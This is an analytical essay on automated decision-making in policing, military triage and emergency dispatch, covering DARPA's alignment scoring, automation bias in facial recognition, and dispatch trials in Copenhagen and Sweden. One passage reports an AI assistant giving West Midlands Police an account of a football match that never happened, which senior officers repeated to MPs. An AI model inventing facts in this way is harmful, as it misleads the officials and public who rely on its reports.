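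The researchers first needed a way to test software without a right answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that they took the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so developers check whether the software's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. For triage, DARPA planned a similar procedure:

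1. Trusted medics respond to difficult scenarios, and their choices reveal attributes such as their willingness to take risks.
2. Researchers map how those attributes vary among the medics.
3. The software responds to the same scenarios and receives an alignment score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely its attributes match those of a group or a particular person.
4. Other triage professionals see decisions from the aligned software, ordinary software and a human, without knowing which is which, and say whom they would trust to decide.

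Kitware, one of the contractors, built software that scores options in one step and chooses between them in another. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target. Suppose the attribute is how much a patient's own wrongdoing should count, and the target is 0.9. If treating an injured thief first scores 0.1 and treating the man who tried to stop him scores 0.8, the software selects the second option because its score is closer to the target. With a target of 0.2, it would select treating the thief first.

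*ALIGN (2025)* describes a scenario much like this, in which the thief has the more serious injuries. A language model with no special instructions chose to treat him first for that reason. When researchers told it to give great weight to moral desert, it chose the other man because he had more "moral merit". *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers (2024)* developed this type of scenario and tested whether a model could make the choice that fitted a given attribute.

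### What the programme has found

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 American military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers assessed each participant's priorities and then showed them decisions from different AI systems. When participants had to choose between software aligned with particular priorities and the ordinary version, they chose the aligned version 85% of the time. This matched the programme's target, which DARPA had raised from 60%, according to Kitware.

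Participants also tended to give higher trust ratings to software whose decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was modest, at about 0.22, so this similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

These results concern what medics would accept, and McVay and colleagues give no results for patients. Two of the attributes they studied show why this matters: how far a medic gives priority to patients who were not at fault, and how far a medic favours patients from his or her own unit. A medic who favours her own unit may well trust software that does the same, but a wounded soldier from another unit has no reason to welcome the software's agreement with her.

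Tuning software to one person also weakens the argument from noise. The software might apply a commander's priorities as consistently at four in the morning as at noon, but two hospitals with different commanders could still treat the same two casualties in opposite orders. A single setting for the whole service would remove that difference, and somebody would then have to decide how much a patient's wrongdoing should count. That could improve accountability, because a parliamentary committee could find and object to a setting of 0.9, while a medic's private preference may never come to light.

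Britain has run its own trials with DARPA's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes exercises at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025 but gives no results. Participants reviewed a supposed medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this helps researchers separate people's views about priorities from their views about machines, but someone who trusts an unnamed medic might not trust the same decisions from a computer.

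Whether the software would replace anyone is also less clear than DARPA's original call suggests. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents it as a tool that supports human judgement without overriding it. McVay and colleagues suggest using it both as an emergency backup and to help people compare courses of action. These uses differ because a medic can reject advice but, after handing over the decision, may not learn what the software chose until it has acted.

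### Discretion moves to the designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the transfer of discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), a study of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials first handled individual cases directly, then with the help of screens and standard forms. Eventually, computers handled most cases. The officials lost much of their discretion, but the people who designed the systems and translated the law into code gained some.

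A speed camera has no discretion, but people use theirs when they decide where to put it and how far above the limit to set it. DARPA similarly observes that before any passenger gets into a self-driving car, its developers have chosen how much risk the software should accept. Supporters of replacing human judgement may therefore be exchanging one visible decision-maker for several who are hard to identify. A driver can identify a constable by the number on his shoulder, but she would usually have no similar way to identify the engineer who decided what the software treats as "urgent" or "dangerous".

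Supporters can answer that designers decide under better conditions, because they have weeks to do it, can consult other people, and do not know which individuals the rule will affect. Critics can also examine one written rule more easily than thousands of decisions by constables. But an agency can keep a written rule secret, as British police chiefs did with the match threshold for facial searches. Moving discretion to designers improves accountability only if their choices are public and people outside the agency can question them.

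### The father and the speed camera

A father drives at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone because his daughter is bleeding badly and he thinks an ambulance would take too long. A police officer who stopped him would see the child and might escort them to hospital, but a speed camera would record only a car travelling too fast.

This objection has a good answer for speeding, because the camera does not delay the father and he can explain himself when the notice arrives. The police may drop the case, or a court may take the circumstances into account. He has to deal with a frightening letter, but waiting to reach a human does not put his daughter at risk. With triage software, however, a casualty who is left until last cannot appeal in time.

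Designers could program the software to pass unusual cases to a person, but that works only when the software detects that a case is unusual. Software with no record of what had alarmed the fire officer in the burning house would not have passed the decision to him.

The person who receives the difficult cases also needs enough practice to handle them. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, warns that officers may lose skills and knowledge when machines take over their work. A dispatcher who takes control only twice a year, because software handles every ordinary emergency, would be in a similar position to the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Joh's later concern counts against her earlier proposal, but it matters less for speeding than for emergency calls, because officers can lose practice with a speed gun without much harm.

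### A claim to a human decision

Some people object to replacement even if the software is accurate and the agency answers for its mistakes. They think a person has a right to have another person decide. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the possible grounds for such a right against the state:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
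- The person affected has an interest in taking part and receiving reasons.
- The state should give each case reasoned, individual attention.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than the person they concern.

Huq concluded that none of these grounds supports a general right. Human officials can be inaccurate, give formulaic reasons and treat people as members of a group, so a human decision does not guarantee what the right is supposed to protect. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match how often events happen. If software estimates a 10% chance of violence for each of 1,000 callers, about 100 of them should experience it. *The Regulatory Review*'s *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

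In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers several purposes for the right as it exists in European data protection law, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to find other ways of strengthening people's control over their lives, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough. He does not propose to leave everything to machines.

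Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that because people decide badly, machines would decide better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Their objection has more force for some decisions than for others. Establishing that a driver was doing 42 mph rarely requires compassion. But the father with the injured daughter needs someone who can understand why he was doing 50, and a right to have a person hear his explanation would give him that without an officer beside every camera. For an arrest, a later hearing is a much poorer substitute, because the person has already lost their liberty.

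### Tasks that fit and tasks that don't

The argument for replacing human judgement is strongest when a machine can measure the relevant fact, people agree on the rule, and an agency can undo a mistake. Speeding, driving through a red light and using a bus lane at the wrong time all meet these conditions. These offences are also common, so an agency can find faults by checking many cases.

Some emergency decisions are suitable for automation in one direction only. Software could send an ambulance as soon as a caller reports that someone has stopped breathing, and a dispatcher could recall it if the call turned out to be a mistake. Letting the same software refuse an ambulance would be much more dangerous, because a wrongful refusal can kill the patient, while an unnecessary journey wastes a crew's time and may delay help for somebody else.

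The invented case of the woman whose former partner was outside her flat shows how much depends on the rule the tool follows. She would still have died if the software had sent patrols in order of its own ranking. A simpler rule, to send a patrol whenever a caller says that a former partner is at the door, might have saved her. It would not have needed the record of last year's assault, and a call handler with six people waiting could not have set it aside. But only one patrol was free, so the managers would have had to decide in advance which other calls could wait.

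A tool should not replace an officer's judgement about whether to arrest someone, because the law requires the officer to hold a suspicion personally and the facts that should prevent an arrest are often unrecorded. Police should not automatically deny a victim protection on the basis of a domestic abuse score either, because the danger is hard to predict and a mistake may be fatal.

Casualty triage mostly fails the test as well, because experts disagree about which rule to use and a death caused by waiting is irreversible. The best case for automating it is DARPA's first example, in which a soldier with little medical training has several wounded people around him. If no medic is available, the software would replace that soldier's guess.

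## Whether operators judge independently of the tool

Every position on accountability assumes something about how independently the person who makes the final decision judges. If an investigator forms his own view of a facial recognition match, it is fair to ask him for his reasons and sensible to build tools that inform him. If he only passes on the software's suggestion, his force has in effect automated the decision without admitting it, and disciplining him will change little.

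### How to measure over-reliance

Automation bias means relying on a tool without adequate checking. It can lead a reviewer to forward the wrong face from a list of possible matches, or a call handler not to ask about weapons because the software found no gun licence.

Measuring this bias requires a comparison group, because people also make mistakes without a tool. Suppose researchers show 100 reviewers photographs of two different people and say that software has matched them, and 30 reviewers accept the match. Another 100 reviewers see the same photographs without being told of a match, and 10 think they show the same person. Being told of a match then accounts for 20 of the 30 mistakes, and the other 10 come from the difficulty of telling the faces apart.

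Some researchers instead give the second group the same advice from a human expert. This tests whether people defer to machines more than to other people, but it would not show if they defer too much to both.

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Researchers measure it by giving people equally reliable advice and varying only whether it fits their beliefs. If officers follow 80% of the recommendations that fit their expectations and 50% of those that don't, the gap is 30 percentage points.

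Such a gap can be reasonable. A detective who knows that a man was in prison on the day of a burglary should reject a match that names him. The gap is a bias when the earlier belief is poor evidence, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group. Unlike automation bias, which leads officers to accept the machine's errors, selective adherence leads them to keep their own errors, which the tool then seems to confirm.

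### The 2026 inspection

The best recent evidence on British police is *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, published in November 2026 by HMICFRS, the inspectorate for England and Wales. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April that year, according to LBC. Experienced investigators generally knew they had to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often understood this less well, and some did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence.

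Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators, who understood the results least, were more likely to request searches.

Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure.

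Only about one in eight eligible users took part, and people who volunteer for a survey on facial recognition may know more about it than their colleagues or have more complaints. The survey covered database users, who run the searches, and most of the existing guidance and training is for them. Investigators who only receive the results may well understand them less.

Much of this is ignorance, which is a different problem from automation bias. An officer who believes that a match counts as evidence is making a mistake that an hour's training could correct. But even an officer who knows that a match is not evidence can see a likeness because the software has suggested one. The inspection documents ignorance much better than it documents automation bias. Forces would still need to test for automation bias even if training fixed the ignorance.

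The inspection gives no rate of over-reliance either, and forces kept too few records to calculate one. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch highlighted HMICFRS's finding that forces were not recording how they used the searches. Without a record of each match and what the investigator did with it, a force cannot know how many matches its investigators rejected.

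National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. LBC reported how forces in England and Wales had done, from figures collected by the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
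| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of territorial forces, so only 12 had demonstrably done the audit. Even a full audit would miss a lot in a small force, because one that makes 1,000 searches a year has to examine only 10 records. If investigators relied too heavily on the software in 5% of cases, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of those cases were among the 10.

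The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached similar conclusions in separate audits of five forces. It found strengths, such as a documented lawful basis and restraint in how much data the forces used, but also inconsistencies that needed significant improvement. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Because the audits dealt with data protection, they are better evidence of whether forces supervise their staff than of how those staff assess a match.

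Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, thinks officers are letting the technology lead them. He founded a unit of "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces who compare CCTV images with custody photographs by eye. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures he obtained under freedom of information law. In the year to March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the rest, about 80%.

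Neville uses the figures to argue for spending on staff. They are also some evidence against his claim that technology leads the police, at least in London, where most identifications still began with a person. They don't measure how carefully anyone checked the 2,126 identifications that began with software.

### Experiments with officials

Controlled experiments can separate a tool's influence from the difficulty of the case. The main experiments on police officers and civil servants date from before 2025 and simulated tools simpler than today's.

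Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just like I thought"*, tested a realistic mock predictive policing system on 124 Dutch police officers. Some officers received a recommendation that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and others received one that contradicted it. Some recommendations included an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement, and explanations made no detectable difference to their trust.

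The officers did not follow the software blindly, which is fairly encouraging for people who rely on officers to catch a tool's mistakes. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that fair software will correct unfair officers. An officer who wrongly suspects a teenager will ignore the software when it disagrees and feel vindicated when it agrees. The result also weakens the case for a common remedy, adding explanations to the tool's output. However, the sample was small, and the officers knew that nobody would be arrested or left unprotected because of their answers.

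Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both biases in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other information they had. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias in that sense.

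The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the result and also tested for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the group the person being judged belonged to, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, but the researchers found no selective adherence.

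Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made the civil servants more alert. Shortly before the third experiment, it emerged that Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating families for childcare benefit fraud. If they are right, officials can learn to resist the bias, at least while a scandal is recent. But the scandal may not be the cause, because civil servants also differ from the general public in training and in how they expect others to judge their answers.

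*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) came closer than either team's study to the task that facial recognition gives a reviewer. Volunteers rated how alike two faces were, after some were told that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to belong to the same person or to different people. Ratings shifted towards the earlier judgement, and it made little difference whether volunteers were told it came from a computer or a person.

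The volunteers who saw a label were still examining the faces, since they could distinguish matching from non-matching pairs as well as people who saw no label. But the label changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. A reviewer influenced in this way would find the work just as demanding as before and would honestly report that he had studied both faces, but he would forward more doubtful pairs as matches. This supports the worry that an officer's suspicion can be sincere without being independent of the alert.

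More recent work with English forces suggests something similar, though less precisely. Federico Iannacci and Stan Karanasios, whose study is not yet published, write in the University of Queensland article that officers have to trust and mistrust the software's recommendations at the same time. They warn that a rule keeping humans in charge can backfire if officers treat those recommendations as objective truth. Their example is West Midlands Police, where senior officers, repeating an AI assistant's account, told MPs about a football match that had never happened.

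### How often Spanish police change the score

Police in Spain use VioGén, a system that rates risk in domestic violence cases, and officers can raise the software's rating. The Eticas Foundation reported in its external audit (2022) that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases.

This figure suggests that officers defer to the software. Critics often cite it as proof, but careful officers could produce the same figure. Suppose that in each of two provinces the software rates 1,000 women and underestimates the danger to 60 of them. Officers in both provinces raise 50 ratings and keep the other 95%. In the first province, all 50 belong to women whose danger the software underestimated, so the officers catch 83% of its dangerous mistakes. In the second, all 50 belong to women whom the software rated correctly, so the officers catch none of those mistakes.

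To tell the two apart, the police would need to know which ratings were wrong, and this is hard to establish when protection may have prevented an attack. They could learn more if officers recorded a rating before seeing the software's. If officers rated women differently from the software in 20% of cases but changed only 5% of its ratings, they would often be giving up their own view. That could still be sensible if the software judged risk more accurately than they did.

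The 95% figure also predates the January 2025 overhaul of VioGén, so it does not show how officers respond to the new version. The system now requires more detailed information, which may lead officers to think harder about a case or may make the resulting score look more authoritative.

### London's first trials

An officer who stops someone after a live facial recognition alert can often find out within minutes whether the alert was right. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the Metropolitan Police ran 10 test deployments between 2016 and 2019, starting at the Notting Hill Carnival, and invited researchers from Essex University to observe.

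Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray attended six of the deployments and published their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could stop them. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

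The officers exercised some judgement, since they rejected more than a third of the alerts, but they also accepted at least 14 wrong ones. They did not stop the 16 people whose alerts they rejected, so nobody knows how many of those alerts were wrong. At best, all 16 were, and the officers caught only 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or 53%. Fussey and Murray observed that officers tended to presume they should intervene once the computer had raised an alert.

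The software has improved greatly since then, and about 1 in 200 of the force's alerts was wrong in 2024–25. At that rate, an officer who handled 40 alerts a year would see a wrong one about once every five years.

People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools, such as hammers, among other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Comparing two faces is easier than finding a hammer in a cluttered picture, and an officer can also ask questions. But officers may still be less likely to notice the software's mistakes when those mistakes are rare.

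### One wrong alert in 26

An officer needs to know how often alerts are wrong to judge one sensibly, but police forces often publish a different number. Western Australia Police began a trial of live facial recognition on 22 June 2026. After three months, the force had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The force gave its error rate as about 0.0009% of the faces scanned.

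The calculation is correct:

8 ÷ 905,117 = 0.0009%, or about 1 in 113,000

This is roughly the chance that the camera will wrongly flag somebody when it scans their face. It helps a shopper decide whether to worry about the van outside, and helps a legislator estimate how many innocent people a deployment will affect.

The officer is in a different position because she never deals with the 904,908 scans that produced no alert. By the time she becomes involved, the system has already flagged someone, and she needs to know how often it is wrong when it does that:

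8 ÷ 209 = 3.8%, or about 1 in 26

Both figures are based on the same eight mistakes. An officer who had heard only the first might think an error almost impossible, and so underestimate its likelihood by a factor of more than 4,000.

The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many of the people walking past are on the watchlist, as in the earlier example of an imaginary town. If a tenth as many people on the watchlist had passed the Australian cameras, there would have been about 20 correct alerts instead of 201, and the same eight wrong alerts would have made up 29% of all alerts.

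The trial ended on 31 October. The figures below come from the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* and, for Essex, from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong as share of scans | Wrong as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
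| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

The Essex system appears about twice as reliable, but one wrong alert in 61 is too few to establish that. The long-run rate of wrong alerts could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to almost 9%. Tony Porter, who works for the supplier, Corsight, partly credited the system's performance to a watchlist of local suspects. This is plausible because local suspects are more likely to walk past and produce correct alerts.

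Even a correct alert is not always a reason to arrest someone. In the first three months in Western Australia, police arrested 79 people, but 114 alerts identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to, and eight led to welfare checks. An officer who assumed that everyone the camera correctly recognised was wanted would have been wrong more than half the time.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected to the official error rate for another reason. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reported that he told The Guardian the true rate would emerge only when the 122 people arrested had been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. But the share not convicted wouldn't measure the camera's error rate. A court may acquit someone the camera identified correctly, because identifying him doesn't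 prove that he committed the offence. Rowlings is right that a count of wrong alerts cannot show whether the arrests were justified.

Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers spoke to the person after each of the nine wrong alerts and that none of the alerts led to an arrest. Force policy requires officers to verify every alert before acting and bars them from arresting someone on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If Blanch's account is complete, officers approached all nine people even though policy required them to check the match first, and the conversations cleared everyone.

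That would mean the officers' questions worked and their visual check failed. But the force may have left out wrong alerts that officers dismissed at the screen, in which case the visual check worked better than it seems and the software worked worse. The force now plans to evaluate the trial itself. It could settle the point by publishing how many alerts officers rejected before they approached anyone, and how many of those rejections were right.

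### When a second check adds little

In its *Summary*, the Home Office cites two human checks as a safeguard, first by a trained user and then by an investigating officer. The second check adds less protection if the officer tends to miss the same mistakes as the user.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 wrong matches, and each person on their own would miss 10% of them. The trained user misses 100. If the investigator's mistakes have nothing to do with the user's, he misses a tenth of those 100, so 10 wrong matches get through both checks:

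0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose that both people usually go wrong for the same reason, which is that the two faces look very much alike. The 100 matches that fooled the user are then the hardest of the 1,000. The investigator might miss 60 of them, and only 40 of the other 900. He still misses 100 out of 1,000, so he is exactly as careful as before, but 60 wrong matches get through. The general rule is:

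chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

In the second case, that is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. If the investigator missed the same 100 matches, the result would be 10%, and his check would add nothing. Multiplying 10% by 10% is valid only when the two checks are independent.

Independent judgment is especially hard with facial recognition. The software searches about 19 million custody photographs for the faces most like the one in the image, so an innocent person it returns will resemble the culprit more than almost anyone else in the database. Both checkers then judge the match by that same resemblance, and they may be looking at the same blurred still. The investigator also knows that a trained colleague has already approved the match, and the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that this would make him more likely to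 agree.

A different kind of check, such as asking the suspect's employer for shift records from the day of the crime, would help more because a close resemblance would not affect the answer. Even that check isn't fully independent, since an investigator who already feels sure may not look very hard for an alibi. But shift records and faces might mislead him for mostly different reasons.

The same problem affects eyewitnesses. Suppose detectives put the software's candidate in a line-up with five other people, and a shopkeeper picks him out as the robber. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that the software's choice helped determine whom she was asked to consider. Her identification is therefore not fully separate evidence, though it feels that way because she never saw the software's result.

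Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a witness who sees the real robber in a line-up picks him 60% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as a tip about his debts, she might pick him 10% of the time. She is then six times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the detectives put the chance of his guilt at 50% before the line-up, they should put it at 6 in 7, or about 86%, after she picks him.

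An innocent man whom software has picked from 19 million photographs looks much more like the robber than an innocent suspect found by other means. A witness might pick him 50% of the time, compared with 60% if he were guilty, so her choice is only 1.2 times as likely if he is guilty. If the detectives started from even odds, they should now put his guilt at about 55%. The witness may be honest, observant and confident, but she has mostly confirmed that he looks like the robber, which the detectives already knew.

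Detroit adopted a rule for this situation after a legal settlement in 2024. According to Eurasia Review, the city's police may not base a line-up only on a facial recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on such a lead and the resulting line-up identification. Detectives must document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

Eurasia Review proposes a similar test for any force: set aside the software's suggestion and ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence. In the shopkeeper's case, the force would also have to set aside the line-up, because detectives would never have put this man in it without the software. His fingerprint on the till would still count, even though they might never have compared it without the software's lead, because what matters is whether the fingerprint could have ruled him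 out.

The test suits retrospective searches, where the police do not yet know whom they are looking for. A live alert for someone with an outstanding warrant is different, because a court has already considered the case against that person. The officer only needs to check whether she has stopped the person named in the alert. She can do this using a name, a date of birth or a tattoo, as long as she does not rely on the face alone.

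## Whether people, tools or both together make fewer errors

An operator who judges independently can still judge badly. If a tool is rarely wrong, an operator who always follows it may do less harm than one who thinks hard about each case and often disagrees. To find out whether this is so, researchers have to compare the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. The most useful comparisons come from ambulance dispatch, child protection and bail hearings.

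### When an override helps

Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. The operator follows 920 of the recommendations and overrides 80. Because there are only two possible answers, either the tool or the operator must be right whenever they disagree. Each correct override therefore removes one of the tool's errors, and each incorrect override adds a new one.

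If 30 of the 80 overrides are correct, the operator removes 30 mistakes and adds 50. If 50 are correct, he removes 50 and adds 30:

900 + 30 − 50 = 880 right

900 + 50 − 30 = 920 right

With 40 correct overrides, the operator would end at 900, the same as the tool alone. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when he is right in more than half of the disagreements.

An operator can fail this test and still be skilled at spotting the tool's mistakes. The tool is wrong in 10% of cases, so 80 overrides chosen at random would catch about eight mistakes. An operator whose 80 overrides catch 30 mistakes does almost four times as well as chance, but would still get more cases right by accepting all of the tool's answers, because the other 50 overrides replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

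The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a person checking its results to reduce errors. About five in every 1,000 of London's live facial recognition alerts were wrong. An officer who spotted all five but also rejected six correct alerts would make one more mistake than an officer who accepted every alert.

When there are more than two options, such as five levels of urgency, the operator and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. Overrides then reduce errors if the operator is right more often than the tool when they disagree.

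### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting mistakes is misleading if some do much more harm than others. For example, an ambulance service might consider one missed cardiac arrest as bad as 50 unnecessary journeys. Its software reports an arrest, but the dispatcher thinks the caller's husband has only fainted. Cancelling the ambulance saves one journey if she is right, but does as much harm as 50 unnecessary journeys if she is wrong. Overrides of this kind therefore reduce harm overall only if she is right more than 50 times in 51, or about 98% of the time.

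In the opposite case, the software reports nothing and she suspects an arrest. Sending an ambulance is worthwhile if she is right more than once in 51 times, or about 2%. The general rule is:

share of overrides that must be right = harm of a wrong override ÷ (harm of a wrong override + benefit of a right one)

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good, overriding breaks even when half the overrides are right. In the example, 50 overrides were right and 30 were wrong, so the number of correct decisions rose from 900 to 920. But if every override had cancelled an ambulance, the operator would have saved 50 unnecessary journeys and missed 30 cardiac arrests.

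A tool can also make fewer errors than people and still be worse, if more of its errors are serious ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a model by Wang and colleagues that classified 60.8% of cases correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model overestimated urgency less often than the specialists (31.1% of cases versus 45.7%) but underestimated it slightly more often (8.1% versus 6.7%). If underestimating is more than about ten times as bad as overestimating, the specialists did better. Testing can't determine how much worse underestimating is, so the agency has to choose a ratio and be ready to defend it.

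The officer who rejected six correct alerts to catch five wrong ones may also have done the right thing. That depends on how bad it is to stop an innocent person compared with missing a wanted one, and the answer should be different for a shoplifter than for a man on his way to attack someone.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher must recognise it from what the caller says, send help and explain how to do chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software meant to help dispatchers in Copenhagen, all nurses or paramedics, recognise cardiac arrest.

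The software analysed the conversation and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer chose at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert or hide it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

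The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. They used a national register to identify the patients who had really had a cardiac arrest. After they excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation, 654 remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
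|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, so dispatchers seem to have waited until they were convinced themselves. In 22 calls, dispatchers had an alert on screen but never recognised the arrest.

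They had some reason for doubt, because cardiac arrests made up less than 1% of calls and about 82% of the alerts were false.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including those hidden from them. They would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Dispatchers' decisions had therefore differed from the software's in roughly 1,573 calls, and the dispatchers had been right in 97% of them. That is well above the share they would need to do less harm than obeying every alert if a missed arrest were only as bad as a wasted response, but just below the 98% they would need if it were as bad as 50 wasted responses.

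If an ambulance service would accept 28 unnecessary responses to recognise one more cardiac arrest, it should want its dispatchers to follow the alerts. But an ambulance sent to a false alarm may not be available for someone else. The trial did not test whether alerts saved lives, and a patient whose cardiac arrest the dispatcher missed may still have got an ambulance.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the alerts. The researchers had planned to include enough calls to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of two points to a gain of seven. The researchers also thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

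The trial compared only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. It therefore could not test for one kind of automation bias, in which dispatchers who get used to alerts become more likely to miss an arrest when no alert appears. The software missed 15% of all cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, and dispatchers missed 22.5%.

### Choosing the next patient in Sweden

Lee and colleagues searched for research on AI in emergency medical dispatch published up to August 2026. Of the 18 studies they included, only one other was a randomised trial.

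*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of software at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. The trial covered situations in which one ambulance became free while several patients with apparently non-urgent problems were waiting. The dispatcher selected these patients on a screen, and in a random half of the situations the software marked the one it rated as most at risk. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose whom to help first.

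The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest, according to a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the software's help and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

The software in Sweden clearly changed what dispatchers did, unlike the alerts in Copenhagen. Dispatchers chose the patient the software had selected 80.9% of the time when they could see its mark and 54.0% when they could not. Agreeing with the software may have felt less risky in Sweden because dispatchers were choosing between patients who all seemed fairly well. In Copenhagen, they had to decide whether to launch a full emergency response because of an alert that was usually false.

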